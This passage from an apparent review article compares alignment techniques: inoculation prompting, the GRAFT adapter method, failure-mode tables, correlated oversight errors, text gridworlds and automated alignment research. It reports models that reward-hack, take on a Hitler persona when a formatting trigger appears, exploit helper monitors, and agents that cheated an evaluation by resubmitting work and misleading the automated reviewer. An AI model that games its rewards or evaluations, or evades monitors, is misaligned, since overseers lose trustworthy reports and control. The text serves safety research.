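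After release, an inoculated model may misbehave more when someone asks it to. Wichers and colleagues found that two of six inoculated models followed such requests more readily than models trained without inoculation. One of them, Qwen 2.5, hacked more when told to and complied with more harmful requests of other kinds. Adding examples of refusals to the training data might help. Preliminary experiments also suggested that inoculation weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model's interpretation of the instruction gradually changes. That would be a serious problem for reinforcement learning, which can run for a long time.

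### Permission that carries over to release

The link between the instruction and the behaviour remains after the instruction is removed. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 models trained on this mix sometimes claimed to be Hitler when a question used the same unusual formatting as the 90 answers. To inoculate other copies, the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The table shows results for questions with that formatting.

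| Training | System prompt in the test | Claimed to be Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without inoculation | None | 31% | 11% |
| With inoculation | None | Almost never | 6% |
| With inoculation | The training instruction | Nearly 100% | 13% |

These figures leave out one of the ten training runs, in which inoculation failed. In the other nine, it worked well until the prompt included the instruction again. The models then claimed to be Hitler about three times as often as models without inoculation. Some models also made this claim when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though results varied greatly between runs. With a differently worded inoculation, the persona returned only for prompts very close to the original.

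Harmless prompts can have the same effect. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" drew misaligned answers from it. The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

These models learned from fixed examples, often written by another model or a person, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to write false answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction. When they restored the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the instruction no longer had any visible effect. The benefit was also large for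 DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training examples also helped, but did not solve the problem.

There is good evidence that permission can carry over after supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, this is an extrapolation, and the results suggest a weaker effect. Few users would type the exact training instruction by chance, but a coding agent reads many files, and one of them could easily contain a note that only the tests matter.

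*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a fix for this loophole: training an inoculated model to answer prompts that include the instruction the way it did when the instruction was absent. This requires another round of training. Developers would also need to test paraphrases of the instruction, since a model could learn to ignore the exact wording and still react to similar wording.

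### How well the explanation holds up

If permission works by making hacks less surprising, an instruction should work only if it describes the behaviour. As expected, Tan and colleagues found that an instruction saying the model's code often had subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, while a similar instruction that did not mention errors failed to prevent it.

They also taught a small model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to write in Spanish, so the model could use an association it had just learned. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an explicit instruction to use capitals, and the explanation doesn't account for this difference.

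The correlations Wichers and colleagues measured also support the explanation, since instructions that brought out more of the behaviour usually gave better protection. The main exception was Qwen-2-7B in the coding setting. None of the instructions made it hack before training, yet they all reduced its hacking afterwards, although in the toy calculation an instruction with no initial effect gives no protection. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond", a difference that is hard to predict from their meaning.

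A stronger hypothesis is that a model learns what kind of system it is. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model detects malicious intent in its training examples and that the instruction accounts for this intent. Their explanation fits the case of strange tastes in art, where an instruction about malice helped although the examples contained no malice. But these experiments measure only a model's answers, so what it concludes about itself remains conjecture. Developers who want to inoculate a new model can't yet derive the right instruction from theory and have to try several.

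### Confining the hack to parameters that developers remove

In October 2026, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, proposed a related method called GRAFT. Instead of an instruction, developers remove part of the network. They start by adding two small sets of parameters, called adapters, to a trained model whose own parameters stay fixed. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning:

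1. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on, and a monitor looks for hacks.
2. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the "forget" adapter, at double strength.
3. If the monitor flags nothing, training updates both adapters.
4. The model also practises on separate tasks that can't be hacked, with only the "retain" adapter switched on.

After training, the developers delete the forget adapter. The monitor never changes the reward for an attempt, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding a hack. Ward and colleagues describe the forget adapter as a kind of inoculation that the model learns during training.

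In the arithmetic game, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of every kind to nearly zero. In a version of the game where hacking was impossible, the model's solve rate was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers ignored the monitor and updated both adapters every time, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts after the deletion, so sending flagged attempts to one adapter did help reduce hacking.

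GRAFT also removed hacks that the monitor could not detect. In one toy task, a 135-million-parameter model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned 0.1 extra points for each of four needless words, including "actually" and "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed", and penalties taught the model to use that word consistently. GRAFT created no incentive to favor it. On average over six such tasks, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested.

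A supervised version addresses the worry about restored permissions more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while the untrained model cheated on about 30%. Ward and colleagues point out that refusing such an instruction isn't always desirable, but the result suggests that the behaviour was harder to bring back. Without the instruction to cheat, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most of the other methods. Each method had only one training run.

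Unlike inoculation prompting, GRAFT needs a monitor during training. If the forget adapter learns something too specific from the detected hacks, undetected ones can end up in the retain adapter and remain after the forget adapter is deleted. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost with it. In some settings the model produced only hacks, which left no honest work to reinforce. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with fixed blind spots. Ward and colleagues did not test language models as judges, although developers would plausibly use them in real training.

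## Comparing techniques by their failure modes

Inoculation prompting and GRAFT have the same aim but different failure modes. To choose between two techniques or combine them, developers need to know when each one fails. Three published comparisons cover larger sets of techniques.

### Eleven proposals and four questions

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks four questions about each proposal:

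- Outer alignment: if the system really pursued its training objective, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a system that pursues that objective and not some other one?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford the method without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for?

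A robot vacuum rewarded for the dust it registers fails on outer alignment. Even with a perfect reward, it could fail on inner alignment if it learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. The last two questions are included because doing nothing is quite safe but useless.

Six of the proposals build on amplification. A person answers questions with a model's help, a new model learns from those answers, and the new model becomes the person's next assistant. In debate, another proposal, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Microscope AI is a pure predictor that people study to find out what it has learned about the data. STEM AI works only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns to model people.

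Hubinger's verdicts are in prose, and most are conditional. The table condenses four of them.

| Proposal | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification by imitation, with regular checks | Depends on the people it imitates | Depends on catching deception early | Good for intellectual work if people can split up hard problems |
| Debate | Depends on whether honest arguments win | Debaters must learn to expose each other's deception | Strong in theory, but human judges limit the training data |
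| Microscope AI | Probably fails in the limit of perfect training | Depends on telling prediction from goal-seeking | Leaves every decision to people |
| STEM AI | Probably fails in the same limit | Model must never consider the outside world | Can't help with alignment research |

The comparison is most useful for finding conditions that several proposals share. Five of the eleven use relaxed adversarial training, which penalises a model according to an overseer's estimate of how likely it is to do something catastrophic. All five need this penalty to push the model consistently away from deception. If the model learns to avoid the penalty by obscuring its internal workings, all five can fail, much as penalties for detected violations do. The other six rely on tools for inspecting a model's internals.

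The comparison can't support a ranking, because Hubinger doesn't estimate how likely each condition is to hold. Hubinger also warns that the proposals' inventors might not endorse these particular versions.

### Helpers that a system could exploit

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compares five approaches that each use a helper model to train or check the main system, as RLHF uses a reward model. It compares them on a single failure mode, in which the main system exploits flaws in the helper.

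| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, such as RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

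The incentive to fool the helper is high in the top two rows because the helper's verdict determines the main system's reward. A system that imitates people gains nothing by fooling its helper, but it reaches roughly human performance at best. In amplification, the model consults copies of itself, so it has good information about the helper's weaknesses but also a reason to avoid them. One bad answer could still spread to all the answers that depend on it.

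Auditing tools give no reward, so a system has less incentive to fool them. A system with long-term goals might still want to pass a final check. Developers may also use audit results to decide whether to stop or change a training run, which creates some selection pressure for systems that fool the tool.

There is good evidence that very capable models have exploitable flaws. FAR.AI cites an experiment with KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games.

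The ratings are judgements, and FAR.AI calls the table subjective. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, adding the two ratings gives the same order as the last column, so the objection to multiplying FMEA's ranks applies here too. The distinction between ability and incentive is more useful than the totals. A penalty for detected violations gives an agent a reason to fool its monitor, while GRAFT's monitor never changes the reward.

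### Seven techniques against seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare techniques across several failure modes at once. RLHF, debate and amplification are among their seven techniques. The other four are:

- AI feedback, in which an AI that follows written principles replaces or supplements human raters.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The hope is that the model will do better than the supervisor's imperfect labels.
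- Representation engineering, which finds patterns in a model's internal activity that match concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. The "shortcut direction" in *From Rebound to Remedy* was a pattern of this kind.
- Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. The disinterested predictor of Bengio and colleagues is a similar idea.

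The columns of their table are conditions that could defeat a technique:

- Safety cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: strong tendencies towards deceptive alignment appear early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people who use them to check one another.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training makes a model misbehave widely.
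- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model extends its alignment training to new situations in a dangerous way.

A cross means the condition is a failure mode of the technique, a tick means it isn't, and a question mark means it's unclear.

| Technique | Safety cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
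|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

RLHF and AI feedback differ only in the collusion column, because people provide all the feedback in RLHF and there is no second AI to collude with. Debate gets a tick for deception because there are formal results in which honest strategies win. It gets a cross for capability because a human judge might be no more able to follow a debate between superintelligent systems than a gorilla could follow one between people. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to split up every task.

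Dung and Mai draw three main conclusions. The cheap techniques (RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all their failure modes, so relying on them alone is very risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but companies in a race probably won't pay for them, though publicly funded projects might. Debate and representation engineering together prevent almost all the failure modes, so researchers should find out whether the two are compatible. Dung and Mai also call for more work on generalisation, because generalisation problems defeat every technique except Scientist AI.

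### Checking the marks

Some of the marks contradict the text. Iterated amplification has ticks for deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write that its systems may be prone to both. By their own definition, a non-negligible chance of failure is enough for a cross. They later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception doesn't threaten, which also suggests that amplification's tick for deception is a mistake. Scientist AI has a question mark for capability, although they conclude that it has this failure mode. The conference version, Dung and Mai (2026), has the same discrepancies.

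Correcting the marks to match the text changes one conclusion. Iterated amplification goes from two crosses to four, and Scientist AI from one to two. Representation engineering also has two, so it ties with Scientist AI for the fewest, and it costs much less.

The case for combining debate with representation engineering also needs care. In their discussion, Dung and Mai treat representation engineering as safe from bad generalisation, but their table gives both techniques a cross for it, so the two still share that failure mode. A developer who used both would also bear the safety cost of both, so a tick for one technique's safety cost doesn't offset a question mark for the other's.

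A tick also doesn't mean that a technique prevents the problem in that column. Representation engineering has a tick for collusion only because it doesn't depend on AI systems checking one another. It can make up for debate's vulnerability to collusion only if it can keep the system safe by itself. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, removing the shortcut direction did not stop most of the hacking.

The marks have no weights, so five unlikely failure modes count as worse than one that is nearly certain. Techniques with the same mark can also fail under different conditions, and so need not fail at the same time. RLHF, AI feedback and debate all have a cross for capability, but RLHF breaks down when people can no longer judge a system's work, AI feedback breaks down when one generation of models is far stronger than the last, and debate perhaps breaks down only at superintelligence. Dung and Mai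 call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. It gives a useful list of questions about each technique, but counting the crosses in a row doesn't measure safety.

### Why shared failures matter

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Suppose each of ten layers fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If the layers always fail together, the probability is 10%, and nine of them add no protection.

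Most real cases probably lie in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two layers with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their failures:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, this gives

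$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$$

The second layer reduces the risk from 10% to 5.5%, not to 1%.

Adding more layers may not help much either. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, considers an event that can defeat every layer at once and happens with probability at most $\gamma$. Otherwise the layers fail independently, with probabilities of at most $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2$ and so on. The chance that they all fail is then at most

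$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2\cdots\varepsilon_n$$

Each new layer shrinks the product but leaves $\gamma$ unchanged. If the event has probability $\gamma$ and always defeats every layer, the total risk can't fall below $\gamma$.

A shared cause of this kind could produce the correlation of 0.5. Suppose it occurs 5.3% of the time and each layer otherwise fails independently 5% of the time. Each layer then fails 10% of the time overall, and any two fail together 5.5% of the time.

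| Layers | All fail, independent | All fail, shared cause | All fail, fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.3% | 10% |

With the shared cause, the last eight layers together reduce the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. RLHF, MONA with a human overseer, and a penalty that depends on a human monitor can also all fail for the same reason, which is that people don't recognise some kind of harm. A fourth technique that relied on the same people would not help with that harm.

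Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails on different occasions to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. The formula can support this. If the joint failure rate is 5.5%, replacing the second layer with one that fails half as often, at the same correlation, lowers the joint rate to 3.8%. Replacing it with one that still fails 10% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.25, lowers the joint rate to 3.3%. How much developers gain from this advice depends on how far they can lower the correlation.

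### Measured correlations

Gorbett and colleagues tested this on AI overseers by having 15 models judge the same true and false claims and counting how often two models accepted the same false one. The correlation between models' errors was 0.25 using the models' answers and 0.28 using probes that read their internal activity. The probes lowered joint errors from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate.

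Choosing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint errors rose slightly. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so for these models accuracy mattered more than diversity.

Developers often need overseers because they don't know the right answers, which makes shared errors hard to count. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this with pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share at least 6 errors. The true number may be higher, because this method misses pairs where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one without contradicting themselves.

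The errors of better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are correlations between errors in probability estimates, so they can't be used directly in a formula for layers that either work or fail.

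*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem in software. Researchers had five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, write 48 programs to the same specification, and found substantial overlap in the programs' failures. A company that uses one model to write code, another to defend it and a third to test it may therefore get less protection than the use of three models suggests.

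These studies compare models rather than safety techniques. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes closer to testing Dung and Mai's claim that representation engineering fails in different conditions from other techniques. It combined filtering of the training data with circuit-breaking, a form of representation engineering that disrupts a model's internal activity when the model starts to produce harmful output. Adding circuit-breaking made the filtered models more resistant to attacks that put examples in the prompt and to attacks on their internal activity. It improved resistance to tampering only slightly, if at all. These results are encouraging for one combination against particular attacks, but they don't show how well it would work against a deceptive model.

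### AI Safety Gridworlds

Expert tables can cover conditions that have never occurred, such as a sudden jump to superintelligence. Shared tests cover fewer conditions but put every system in the same situation. Jan Leike and colleagues published an early set of these tests, AI Safety Gridworlds, in 2017. An agent moves around a small grid and receives a visible reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want. The reward and the score differ in five of the nine environments. In the other four they are the same, and the difficulty comes from dangers or changes in the environment. Some of the side-effect tests also used hidden scores.

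In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao turned all nine environments into text for language models. They tested models on the tomato game and the following three environments.

- Absent Supervisor: a shortcut costs visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score.
- Boat Race: the agent gets visible reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps.
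- Off-switch: a tile on the way to the goal may shut the agent down, and the agent should not resist.

| Environment | GPT-5-mini, visible | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Off-switch | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Both models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow, while the Qwen model completed laps. Stepping back and forth earned less visible reward than completing laps, so it was a poor strategy even by the flawed measure, though Çağatan and Zhao call it an exploit. The prompts didn't state the goal. When the researchers told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below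 48.4.

The Qwen model's high hidden score in the off-switch game was an accident. It mistook the shutdown tile for an object, walked onto it and concluded that it had picked the object up. A hidden score can therefore show that an agent didn't resist shutdown without showing that it would accept a shutdown it understood.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward of four environments. In Absent Supervisor, the largest did better than the others on both visible reward (about 40) and hidden score (about 25), but the gap between the two remained. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, because they found the back-and-forth exploit at once and never tried completing a lap.

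Assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, and showing them more of their past moves all failed to fix this. Rewarding the models for choosing more randomly also failed, and a stronger version of that reward made training collapse. Training did help the models cope with a changed grid layout. In another environment where the two scores are the same, several models learned to walk into water, because drowning quickly lost them less reward than wandering around in search of the goal.

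The study compares models and training settings, so it can't show whether debate is safer than RLHF. But researchers could use the same environments to test any technique that changes how an agent trains, and the hidden score would show some failures that the visible reward doesn't.

### Ten failures and automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger common test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten specified failures. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing methods and sharing their results. The agents had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model with each method.

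Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If any share is zero or below, the overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The next table gives the best result for each failure.

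| Failure | Behaviour tested | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows is false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group determine the answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
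| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in most cases to longer conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke the behaviour. These results are much stronger evidence than an expert's tick, but most of the figures are the best of about 150 attempts, so luck has inflated them somewhat.

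For a human baseline, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents found a better method for all seven failures they worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. In three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas as the agents could.

The agents also tried to exploit the test. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the detected attempts became a reported result, but an agent that tried harder to cheat might have escaped the monitor, which checked the attempts only afterwards.

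A fix for one failure can make another worse. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 therefore had to reduce all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 5's method closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This experiment used an AI auditor instead of the public benchmarks to score the model, and it measured only the ten chosen failures.

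The scores don't correspond directly to Dung and Mai's columns. The deception tests asked whether Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, would state a known falsehood under pressure, while Dung and Mai worry about deceptive alignment. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also note that the agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark.

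Average scores also don't show whether two methods fail on the same cases. Researchers could check by running both methods on the same prompts and counting the joint failures. Suppose each method fails on 100 of 1,000 jailbreaks. About 10 joint failures would be consistent with independence, and 55 would mean a correlation of 0.5. If all 100 failures were shared, the second method would add no protection.
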